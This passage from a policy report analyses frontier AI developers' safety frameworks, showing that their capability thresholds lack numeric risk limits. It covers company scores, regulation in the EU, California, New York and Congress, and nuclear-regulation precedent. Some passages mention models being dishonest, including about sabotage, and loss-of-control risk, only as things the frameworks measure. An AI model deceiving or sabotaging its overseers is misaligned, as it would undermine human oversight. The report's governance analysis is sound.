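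The assessors turned Campos and colleagues' framework into 65 criteria and scored every company on each, for a total of 780 scores. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention a practice, 25% for partial coverage with few details, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary one. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider". Two more researchers then reviewed every score for consistency.

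Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. As a group, the companies were weakest in risk analysis and evaluation, which covers both tiers of a two-tier scheme. A hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% on this part, so the weakness is not limited to a few lagging companies.

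Meta scored highest on defining a risk tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. The other nine companies scored below 10%. No company expressed its tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. Meta had the top score on that criterion, 10%, partly because it expressed hope that its approach would encourage research on quantifying risks and benefits.

Stelling and colleagues also looked for evidence that each company's capability thresholds and safeguards together keep risk within its tolerance, but no company provided it. Google DeepMind came closest, with a score of 50%, because it explains why certain capabilities call for certain levels of protection against theft. For example, someone who stole a model that was good at AI research could use it to build more powerful models. This is a sound argument for better security, but it doesn't establish how much risk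 remains. DeepMind also hadn't defined the "severe harm" it wanted to avoid.

SaferAI has a conflict of interest in judging two-tier schemes. Its criteria come from a framework that Campos and Papadatos helped write, and both also worked on the assessment, so a company that rejects their approach gets a low score by design. SaferAI also contributed to the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third overall. Its involvement with G42 matters little for this question, since G42 was among the nine companies that scored below 10% on risk tolerance. The central finding doesn't depend on anyone's scoring, because readers can check the frameworks for a probability themselves.

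The assessors read only the published frameworks, so they would have missed any limit that a company keeps private. Such a limit might influence decisions, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it did or whether the company had changed it. Published commitments are not fully reliable either. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had promised to share evaluation results. The assessors also checked whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is good, so a company could score well with capability thresholds that are far too high.

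### A size of harm without a probability

OpenAI and xAI each give figures for the severity of harm but not for its probability, which a risk threshold also needs. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. In the framework that Stelling and colleagues assessed, xAI refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism, but gives no equivalent figure for loss of control over AI.

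Without a probability, these figures barely constrain a capability threshold. A 1% yearly chance of a $200 billion loss gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year, while a 0.001% chance gives $2 million. OpenAI's definition is consistent with accepting either. In the earlier invented table, that thousandfold difference would move the capability threshold by about 100 points, the whole range of Cybench.

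OpenAI has published two levels of harm, one in its Preparedness Framework and one in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The latter, added in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. It covers risks including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That dollar figure is at least a hundred times smaller than the one in the Preparedness Framework.

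Yet the main capability thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are almost the same in both documents. In each, a model meets one threshold if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known biological or chemical threats than the tools available in 2021. A model meets the highest cyber threshold in each if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention. The thresholds overlap because the newer framework, as OpenAI (2026) describes it, applies relevant parts of the older one.

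This comparison is close to the test for a decorative number, except that severity changes instead of probability. If OpenAI had calculated its capability thresholds from the size of the harm, a hundredfold change in that size would probably have moved at least one of them. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two figures define which risks each document covers, not how much risk OpenAI will accept, and the same capability could lead to harms of either size.

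Meta uses the outcome-based approach described earlier. One outcome it wants to prevent is the automated takeover of a large company's network, even one protected by fully updated software and multi-factor authentication. For this outcome, Meta describes an attack scenario and a capability that would help bring it about, such as solving complex hacking exercises as reliably as a professional. Meta therefore works from the harm back to the capability, which is the right direction for a two-tier scheme.

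Meta then asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" the scenario, and a yes-or-no question can miss a large increase in risk. Suppose criminals had a 10% yearly chance of carrying out such an attack without the model and a 40% chance with it. Meta could conclude that the model doesn't uniquely enable the attack, because it was already possible. But the model would add 30 percentage points of risk, which is 30 times what a one-point limit on marginal risk would allow.

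Two of the smaller frameworks assess the likelihood of harm. Cohere grades the likelihood and severity of harms from low to very high, and NVIDIA multiplies likelihood by severity and observability. Stelling and colleagues found that neither company applies its grades to step-by-step risk models. A limit on such grades could serve as an upper tier if each grade stood for a range of probabilities, with "low" meaning, say, less than 0.1% a year. Otherwise, two analysts could agree that a risk is low even if their estimates differed by a factor of a hundred.

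### Numbers that describe models

Some of the numbers in company frameworks look like risk limits but limit the model's behaviour, not harm. xAI limits how often its models may answer restricted requests and how often they may be dishonest. A limit on answers is a reasonable key control indicator, because it measures how well a safeguard works. But if a company capped the answer rate at 5%, an attacker who made 20 independent attempts could still have about a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The damage would depend on the number of attackers and what they could do with the answers. The dishonesty rate is even less closely tied to harm, since a model can be dishonest about a trivial matter or about sabotage.

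OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement also contains a number. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a generation's worth of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. Anthropic has a similar threshold, which a model can reach by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. These figures make the capability thresholds easier to test, but the choice of five rather than two or ten still needs a justification. A risk threshold would be one way to provide it.

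### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish now

Stelling and colleagues scored a May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company rewrote in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version that took effect in July, still uses capability thresholds and still contains no numeric risk threshold. It includes the phrase "risk thresholds", but Anthropic appears to mean the capability levels.

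One of these levels is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic thinks the developer of a model that reaches this level should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic doesn't specify whether "significantly" would cover a rise in yearly risk from 0.01% to 0.02%, which doubles the risk, or one from 1% to 1.2%, which increases it by only a fifth but adds twenty times as many percentage points.

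Anthropic now also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In each report, it must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, for each type of threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says these reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the policy requires an assessment of the level of risk, not a probability.

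Even if a Risk Report put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 2%, the policy contains no limit to compare it with. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, would decide whether to go ahead. If the decision relied heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust would also have to approve the report. Outsiders could still learn more from published estimates than from any framework today, but only after the decision. If one report gave 0.5% and a later one gave 2%, they would know that Anthropic had been willing to accept 2%.

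OpenAI doesn't give a figure for acceptable risk, but its process is otherwise close to what Koessler and colleagues call direct use of a risk threshold. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI says it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control, and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If the risk remaining after safeguards is above "acceptable levels", OpenAI won't deploy the model until it has added further protections. It also records why it considers the risk acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail.

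To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, OpenAI reviews the capability tiers for each type of risk and adds a safety margin. For instance, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had. In a two-tier scheme, by contrast, the acceptable level of risk would determine where the tiers are set. Judging risk by the tiers can't reveal that a tier is in the wrong place.

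The Preparedness Framework remains OpenAI's main policy for the most serious risks, though *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising it. In September 2026, OpenAI decided under this framework that its Astra model was the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, given the right tools and access, the model can find and work out how to exploit unknown security flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

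That classification required stronger safeguards, although the threshold doesn't specify a probability of harm. A qualitative capability threshold can therefore have consequences without an upper tier. But outsiders can't judge whether the new safeguards are strong enough, because the framework requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute. With a published limit and a risk estimate, outsiders could ask whether that monitoring brings Astra within the limit or whether OpenAI needs to use more compute.

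### The industry's reasons

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains why its members' risk estimates are still mostly qualitative. Nuclear engineers can often use records of how often components fail, while AI developers rely on expert opinion and have to prepare for abilities that no model yet has. Aviation safety rules also deal mainly with accidents, whereas many of the harms in AI frameworks would come from people deliberately misusing a model.

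The last difference is a serious obstacle. Criminals can change their methods when a company improves its defences, so an estimate based on last year's attacks may be wrong even if the analysts made no mistakes.

But these are mainly reasons to distrust estimates, and a company doesn't need an estimate to set a limit. It could decide to accept at most a 0.1% yearly chance of causing 1,000 deaths without yet knowing how to calculate that chance for any model. In its earlier brief on thresholds, the Frontier Model Forum expected risk thresholds to become a more direct basis for decisions "if and when robust estimation methods are available". Until then, a company might reasonably worry that a limit would give false reassurance if it can't check whether its models meet it. It might also worry about lawsuits. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed public commitments can create legal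 exposure.

The Frontier Model Forum also argues that developers should not decide how to balance risks and benefits on their own. That is a fair reason for a company to hesitate to set a number alone. It would be more convincing if companies were asking outsiders for one, but nearly all of the twelve scored 0% on seeking outside guidance about their risk tolerance.

Competition is another reason. Developers can compare the risk from a new model with a fixed point in the past or with what is possible today. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a fixed baseline could hold a company back while less careful rivals carry on. But a moving baseline allows "risk creep", where small increases in risk can add up as a company resets its baseline at every release.

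Companies measure the risk their models add against different baselines. OpenAI compares its models' help with biological weapons to the help available from the tools of 2021, and Anthropic compares help with novel weapons to a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta compare their models to the tools now available. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore already have the fixed baseline that a limit on marginal risk would need. But OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival.

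Anthropic makes the competitive argument at more length. It no longer promises to keep the risk from its own models acceptable regardless of what other developers do. It argues that if it paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It does promise to delay a model that reaches its threshold for automating AI research if it has a clear lead over its rivals and can't yet make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained.

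This is an argument against a limit that would force one company to stop while others continue. It is weaker against the looser GovAI proposal, under which a company could publish a limit, exceed it for a good reason, and explain why. Anthropic has already accepted part of that idea by promising to acknowledge when its models pose "significant risks in absolute terms", even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. With a number, readers would know how high the risk must be before Anthropic acknowledges it.

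### Two thresholds in sequence

The Frontier Model Forum also describes current frameworks as having two thresholds, which could easily be mistaken for a two-tier scheme. A model first reaches an *enabling capability threshold*, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. The developer then adds safeguards and checks the model against an *acceptable training or deployment threshold*, which determines whether the developer may release it or train it further.

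In the Cybench example, the enabling capability threshold would be a score of 60%. The deployment threshold would be the judgement that a model with security level 3 is safe enough to release. The developer applies both to a particular model, one after the other. A risk threshold in a two-tier scheme comes before either, because the developer uses it to choose the 60% score.

Companies also word the deployment threshold loosely. Amazon asks whether its safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks", for instance by keeping attackers from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability. Microsoft asks whether its measures "effectively reduce potential harms". Meta sorts models into moderate, high and critical risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that it hadn't defined "moderate".

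A company could turn its deployment threshold into a numeric risk threshold by requiring, say, that the remaining risk be below 1% a year. If the company checked this only after a model scored 60%, the limit would constrain models at or above that score but not a model that scored 59%, even if a surge in the number of criminals had raised that model's risk to 3%. To catch that model, the company would also have to use the 1% limit to set the capability threshold.

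## Who should set each tier, and what do regulators require?

Choosing a risk threshold mostly means judging how much danger people should have to accept, while deriving a capability threshold from it is mostly estimation, so different organisations could do each. A company could set both tiers, a regulator could set the risk threshold and leave companies to derive capability thresholds from it, or a regulator could set the capability thresholds directly. Currently, companies choose their own capability thresholds without a numeric risk threshold to derive them from, and the main laws passed so far don't change this.

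### Leaving both tiers to the company

A company that sets both tiers has to do all the estimating. It can test its models however it likes and see how customers use them, but it usually knows less about criminals than police or intelligence agencies do.

An outside auditor with enough access can check whether the company follows its own rules. If its policy requires security level 3 at a Cybench score of 60%, the auditor can rerun the test and inspect the security. But the auditor can't judge whether 1% a year was an acceptable limit, because nobody outside the company has defined what is acceptable.

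Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, object to this arrangement and use Google as an example. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the company's early-warning level for help with cyberattacks. Google had chosen the level, judged whether the model had reached it, and decided how to respond. They point out that food and drug manufacturers are not the sole judges of whether their own products are safe.

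Self-regulation also rewards lenient companies, even if every company estimates risk honestly. In the worked example with 20 attacks a year, a company that permits 0.5 percentage points of added risk needs safeguards once its model scores about 45%. A rival that permits two points can wait until about 70%. Only the stricter company has to pay for safeguards on models that score between those levels.

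### A regulator's limit and a company's estimates

If a regulator sets one limit for everyone, companies can no longer gain an advantage by choosing a looser one. A regulator can also divide a total risk budget among companies, which no single company can do. Ten developers sharing a 1% yearly limit equally would get about 0.1% each. In the earlier invented table, where risk doubles with every ten points on the test, that would lower each company's capability thresholds by about 33 points. The regulator would also need a rule for newcomers, since an eleventh developer either reduces everyone else's share or raises the total.

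The companies would still do most of the estimating, however, and the regulator would have to check their work. In the worked example, a company that assumes ten attacks a year arrives at a capability threshold of about 70%, while one that assumes 50 arrives at 40%. Both can claim to comply with the same limit of one percentage point. A regulator that suspects the first company of cheating can't show that the company broke the rule without its own estimate of the number of attacks.

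One solution is for the regulator to set the inputs that don't depend on the model. It could publish figures for the number of attacks and the damage each one does, and ask companies to estimate only the uplift. Two companies with equally capable models would then use the same number of attacks, and any remaining disagreement would be about how much the models help. Researchers can test that, at least partly, with trials like the one that gave novices laboratory tasks. The companies would still have a motive to report low uplift, so someone else should probably run the trials and choose the experts.

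This arrangement would make the regulator responsible for errors in estimating how often criminals attack. If it published a figure of 20 attacks a year and the real number rose to 100, every company could comply while adding five times the permitted risk. The regulator would therefore have to revise its figures as often as a careful company would.

### Capability levels set by a regulator

If the regulator sets the capability levels, it does the estimating once for the whole industry. A company only has to test its models and maintain the required safeguards. This is the easiest arrangement to enforce, because an independent tester can repeat the test and see whether a model scores 60%. Nobody has to settle an argument about the number of criminals each time a company releases a model.

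The main drawback is that regulation is slow. Cybench became too easy for leading models in under a year and a half, and a rule based on that test could easily have taken as long to draft and bring into force. The regulator would do better to put the duty to test in the law and specify the tests and scores in guidance that it can revise every few months.

Some dangers have no accepted test to put in the guidance. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a federal proposal and found that the proposal's evaluations of severe risks and its third-party audits depended on methods that did not yet exist. The missing methods included measures of loss of control and of *recursive self-improvement*, where AI systems help to build more capable successors. The proposal also relied on certified assessors, a profession that would take years to establish.

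Having a regulator set the capability thresholds (the lower tier) doesn't guarantee that anyone will set a risk limit (the upper tier). A regulator could adopt a score of 60% as a capability threshold because several companies already use it, without calculating how much risk that score allows. An unstated judgement about acceptable risk would then have the force of law. The regulator could avoid this by publishing the risk limit and the calculation behind each capability threshold.

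Capability levels set by a government also have to work for companies that release models in different ways. A single threshold score is too strict for a company with a few vetted customers, too lenient for one that lets anyone download its model, or both. The regulator could set different scores for different kinds of release, but it would need a risk estimate for each.

### What the surveyed experts wanted

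The OECD's autumn 2024 *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* asked experts who should set thresholds, with answers again on a scale from -2 to 2.

| Who should set thresholds | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| AI companies alone | -1.43 |
| AI companies alone for now, governments eventually | -1.03 |
| Governments alone | -0.42 |
| Governments and AI companies together | -0.03 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |

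The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* gave an example of the joint option in which governments set outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds. This is close to a scheme in which a regulator chooses the risk limit, and the experts were neutral about it. Given how much they preferred panels, they may have disliked the exclusion of other parties more than the division of labour between governments and companies.

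A panel of the public could reasonably choose the upper tier. Deciding whether a 1% yearly chance of a $500 million attack is acceptable requires values more than expertise, and the people at risk ought to have some influence over the decision. But such a panel is poorly suited to working out that a 1% chance corresponds to a score of 60%. Some respondents were similarly concerned that members of the public may lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

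Of their concerns, the experts agreed most strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within risk thresholds (1.44). They also agreed that reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking (1.23). These answers help explain why the experts wanted risk thresholds to inform deployment but were neutral about a strict rule against deploying a system that exceeds one. According to the survey, the main reason for that neutrality was that risk estimates are unreliable.

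Respondents also showed little enthusiasm for numeric thresholds. The statement that thresholds should be quantitative, or at least expressed as ranges, averaged 0.62, and 32% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. They agreed much more strongly that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold (1.56). A numeric risk limit is hard for outsiders to verify unless the company also discloses its risk model.

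The survey's respondents are not a representative sample of any profession. The organisers invited 379 experts, most of them from the OECD's network; 166 took part and only 116 finished. About three-fifths of respondents lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or France. The organisers acknowledge that asking so many questions about thresholds may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Jonas Schuett, who led the survey, had co-written the GovAI proposal, though outside researchers checked the questions for bias.

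It is reasonable to conclude that the private-sector experts who answered the survey were less supportive than other respondents of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.36 to 1.2 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But the published averages for this and the other sector comparisons are all multiples of 1/12 for the private sector and 1/33 for everyone else, which suggests that the comparisons may rest on as few as 12 people from companies and 33 others. The survey can't show what AI developers as a group thought in 2024, let alone what they think now.

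### Thresholds that every company shares

Two academic proposals from 2025 focus on setting common thresholds for the whole industry. Raman and colleagues' recommendations, from the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, cover eight kinds of risk, according to Newman and colleagues' summary. Weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy already appear in company frameworks. The other five are manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Raman and colleagues want many parties to deliberate over the thresholds, which should include safety margins for uncertainty.

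Newman and colleagues argue that independently chosen thresholds could give the whole industry a shared basis for refusing to release a model. This would weaken the competitive argument for leniency, because a company's rivals would also be supposed to stop at the shared threshold. But without enforcement, a company that respected the threshold would still be at a disadvantage.

Caputo and colleagues wrote their memo to lay the groundwork for a common standard of risk tiers. They prefer to define tiers by numbers where possible, then by scenarios, then by capabilities, and this order matters more once companies share the tiers. If two companies both place a model in the third tier for cyberattacks, outsiders should be able to assume that both mean roughly the same danger. They could check this by comparing the companies' estimates if the tier were numeric, but if it were defined by a scenario,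 such as an attack that shuts down a hospital network, they would first have to find out whether both companies had imagined the same hospital and attackers.

Common tiers would make differences between companies visible without requiring anyone to agree on the estimates. Suppose one company estimates its model's risk at 0.5% a year and another estimates 5% for a model with the same test scores. At least one estimate is probably wrong, unless the companies release their models very differently. Nobody can make this comparison now because companies' frameworks use different categories.

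### The rules in the EU, California and New York

The main rules that governments have adopted set at most the size of the harm. None sets an acceptable probability.

| | Size of harm | Acceptable probability | Capability levels | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | No figure | No figure | Developer defines them | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure | Developer defines and publishes them | In force since January 2026 |
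| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | No figure | Developer defines and publishes them | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a two-tier scheme. Developers that sign it must explain how they decide whether a *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale risk from the most capable models, is acceptable. They do so mainly by defining risk tiers, which the Code requires them to base on model capabilities. The Code also allows them to add risk estimates. In this report's terms, the Code's "risk tiers" are capability thresholds, and the upper tier is optional.

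METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, outlines how a framework based on the Code would work. The developer compares its risk assessment with the tiers, checks how well its safeguards work against that risk, and applies a safety margin that depends on how uncertain it is. The result determines whether the developer may continue developing the model, sell it or use it. The procedure resembles the one Campos and colleagues want, except that the developer chooses the tiers and they are not tied to a fixed limit.

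The Code could become stricter over time because signatories promise a "state-of-the-art" framework, which the Code defines as one that is at the forefront of research and goes beyond best practice. If methods for estimating risk improve, the European Commission could argue that a framework without a numeric risk threshold no longer meets that definition. As long as researchers advise against using their own numbers for decisions, a developer can cite that advice as a good counterargument.

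Signing the Code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties to assess and reduce systemic risk are binding and have applied since August 2025. A developer that doesn't sign must show that it complies in some other way. The Act defines risk by probability and severity but gives no figure for either.

California and New York regulate mainly by requiring disclosure. LawAI, a legal research organisation, describes both states' laws as imposing transparency and incident-reporting requirements. The laws define catastrophic risk but let developers decide at what capability level it arises and which safeguards are enough.

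SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, which makes a company's voluntary capability threshold enforceable. It may also discourage companies from publishing a numeric limit, because the state's lawyers can test a promise to keep yearly risk below 1% against the company's internal estimates much more easily than a promise of "appropriate" safeguards. Requiring every large developer to publish a number would remove this incentive to be vague.

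The definition of catastrophe also leaves out a large part of the risk from cybercrime. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, both state laws require the deaths, injuries or damage to come from a "single incident". If a model helped criminals commit 20,000 frauds costing $100,000 each, the damage would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to $1 billion. A company that calculates a capability threshold from the state definition could therefore ignore the kind of crime that makes up most of Anterola and colleagues' estimate.

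The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft of June 2026, didn't specify that the harm had to come from a single incident, as the Future of Privacy Forum also notes. The 20,000 frauds might have counted under that wording. The bill that followed a month later restored the single-incident condition.

### Proposals in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, has an unusual upper tier. Under its July 2026 text, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The bill sets no maximum probability, so the acceptable risk depends on how useful the model is.

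If benefits and harms are both measured as expected values, a model worth $5 billion a year to society could carry almost a 1% yearly chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. A model worth $500 million a year could carry only about a 0.1% chance of the same catastrophe. The most useful models are often also the most capable, so the limit would tend to loosen as models became more dangerous, whereas a fixed risk threshold would not.

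The test also doesn't by itself require a developer to take cheap precautions. Suppose the $5 billion model has an expected catastrophic loss of $4 billion a year, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that loss. The benefits already outweigh the risk, so the developer could pass the test without the safeguard. For risks that are neither negligible nor unacceptable, the surveyed experts instead agreed (0.90) that companies should keep adding safeguards until the cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

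The company still sets the lower tier. The U.S. House of Representatives text would require large developers to identify "risk thresholds" for assessing whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk. Despite the name, these are capability thresholds. However, the bill would direct a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for company frameworks within 180 days. The official might be able to require numeric risk limits, though the bill's list of required contents doesn't include them.

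Under the July bill, independent verification organisations, which are private bodies licensed by the government, would do much of the checking of the largest developers. Each of these developers would have to hire one to assess continuously whether its framework and safeguards achieve acceptable mitigation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), the Massachusetts Democrat who worked on the bill. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods when applying for a licence, and the Commerce Department would have to find them adequate.

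This makes the verifier a fourth party that might have to estimate risk. To apply the benefit test, a verifier would need some view of how likely a catastrophe is, and two verifiers could reach very different views. A developer could then hire the one whose methods produced the lower risk estimate. The bill tries to prevent capture with rules on conflicts of interest and funding. It would also require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved failed to achieve acceptable mitigation, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix.

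Revocation is a serious penalty, but mistakes about rare events are hard to detect. If a verifier approved a model as having a 1% yearly risk of catastrophe when the true risk was 5%, there would still be a 95% chance that the first year passed without one. The government would need to check the estimates directly, which brings back the problem the verifiers were supposed to solve.

Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with two other proposals and finds it the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, again with help from independent verifiers. Unless the regulator published the risk it was willing to accept, companies would have to infer the limit from which models it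 approved or refused.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would give the government the largest role. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, the draft therefore leaves the decision about acceptable risk partly to one official's judgement in each case. It could produce enforceable capability levels that are not based on a numeric risk limit.

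The draft would also allow the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, to make companies limit how fast their models gain capabilities. Such a limit belongs to neither tier, but it could help a two-tier scheme by giving analysts more time to update the risk model before an AI system reaches the next capability threshold. In the invented table, a model's risk doubles in a year if it gains ten points and rises eightfold if it gains 30.

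Outside Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) proposed in August that the federal government set binding standards for each developer's framework. Government examiners would check compliance first, and accredited private verifiers would help only once there was a market for them that could resist capture. This reverses the FRONTIER Act's order and would give the government time to build its own expertise in estimating risk. A September coalition letter to the Senate, signed by ARI, Consumer Reports, Common Cause and others, also asked for the government, not companies, to set standards. Senator Maria Cantwell's October 2026 principles call for mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, according to *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI* (Stiffler, 2026).

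None of the three bills had become law by early December 2026, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed. A White House task force has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Those auditors can check whether a company has followed its own capability thresholds, but unless the government sets a risk limit, they have no agreed standard for judging whether the company set those thresholds at the right level.

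## What happened to numeric limits in nuclear power and aviation?

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had numeric goals for reactor safety since 1986, and civil aviation limits each type of catastrophic failure to one per billion flight-hours. In both industries, engineers and inspectors mostly work with lower-level requirements instead of these numbers. Koessler and colleagues cite US nuclear regulation as an exception to the direct use of risk thresholds elsewhere, which makes it the closest precedent for a two-tier scheme.

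### The nuclear health objectives

In 1954 Congress made "adequate protection" of the public the standard for nuclear plants but didn't define the term. Nobody had a method for calculating the risk from a reactor until 1975, so regulators made pessimistic assumptions about accidents and required several layers of defence. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, two official inquiries told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain its approach to safety better. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted trial goals in 1980. The Commission, the NRC's governing body, evaluated a later version for two years and adopted a final policy in 1986.

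That policy contains two *quantitative health objectives*. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. Guidance for newer reactors converts these percentages into annual risks of 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer.

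Both objectives limit the risk to an individual, not the number of deaths. A plant beside a city and a plant in the desert get the same result if the average person living near each faces the same risk, even though an accident near the city could kill far more people. The advisory committee's 1980 draft had also limited total deaths and given extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once, but the final objectives do neither. An individual limit would be a poor choice for an AI system that could endanger the whole world, since a limit of one in a million a year would allow 8,000 expected deaths a year among eight billion people.

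### From health objectives to working limits

Analysts use *probabilistic risk assessment* to check a plant against the health objectives. They estimate how often equipment failures and other events would combine to damage the reactor core, how often the damage would lead to a release of radioactive material, and how many people the release would harm. Each stage adds uncertainty, so NRC staff usually apply limits to the earlier stages.

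| What the NRC limits | Level |
|---|---|
| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | 5 in 10 million per year |
| Large release before nearby residents can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor per year |
| Core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year |

The limit on large early releases comes from the health objective for prompt deaths. NRC staff looked at existing risk assessments and chose a release rate that would meet the objective without being much stricter than necessary. The limit of 1 in 100,000 matches the objective of 5 in 10 million if a large early release gives the average person within a mile a 5% chance of dying. By that arithmetic, a health objective ten times stricter would require a release limit ten times stricter.

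The core damage limit has a different origin. The advisory committee and an industry group, the Atomic Industrial Forum, were both discussing a figure of 1 in 10,000 in 1980, before the NRC first proposed the 0.1% health objectives in 1982. The industry group wanted accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to happen no more than about once in several decades across all the reactors it expected. The committee thought earthquakes, sabotage and other complications would make it hard to demonstrate a much lower rate with high confidence. Neither reason depends on the health objectives, so making those objectives ten times stricter might well leave the core damage limit unchanged.

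### A working limit the health objectives removed

The health objectives did affect one working limit, by showing that it was too strict. The 1986 policy suggested keeping the frequency of a "large release" below one in a million per reactor per year, but didn't define the term. The Commission asked its staff for a definition, and in 1990 it still believed the guideline was within a factor of ten of the health objectives.

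In 1993 the staff reported that the guideline would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, whichever definition they used. The advisory committee added that a definition consistent with the objectives would be redundant, and that any other definition would in effect replace them. The Commission ended the work that June. When the staff proposed the limit on large *early* releases in 1997, they derived it from the health objective instead.

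This is evidence that an upper tier can constrain a lower one. But the NRC took seven years to find and act on an error of several orders of magnitude in its own limit, even though it had far better data than AI developers have.

The surviving working limits influence two kinds of decision. When an owner wants to change a plant's licensed design, the NRC compares the estimated risk with both limits. Under the 1997 guidelines, it expected the owner of a plant above either limit to propose only changes that would reduce that risk or leave it the same.

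The other kind of decision is whether to impose a new requirement on existing plants, which the NRC calls a *backfit*. Unless the requirement is necessary for adequate protection, it must increase safety substantially and justify its cost. Under the agency's 1995 guidelines, a reduction in core damage frequency of at least 1 in 10,000 per year is clearly substantial. If a plant's estimated frequency is already 1 in 20,000 per year, even eliminating core damage entirely wouldn't reduce it by that much. NRC staff then need a different argument, for instance that the containment building would be likely to fail early if the core were damaged. A senior manager can also decide that the screening criteria don't apply.

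In day-to-day work, the lower limits have largely replaced the health objectives. The advisory committee concluded in 1996 that relying on the health objectives alone was impractical for routine decisions about individual plants. A year later it recommended making the core damage limit a fundamental goal, committee member George Apostolakis recalls in an NRC meeting transcript. According to an NRC memo, the Commission rejected a related proposal to make preventing severe core damage a qualitative safety goal, and told staff to state that safety goals are "goals" and not limits. In 2001 it also declined to issue a revised policy that would have included both working limits. The 1986 policy statement remains unchanged, so it still omits the numbers that staff use most.

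### Decisions the numbers didn't settle

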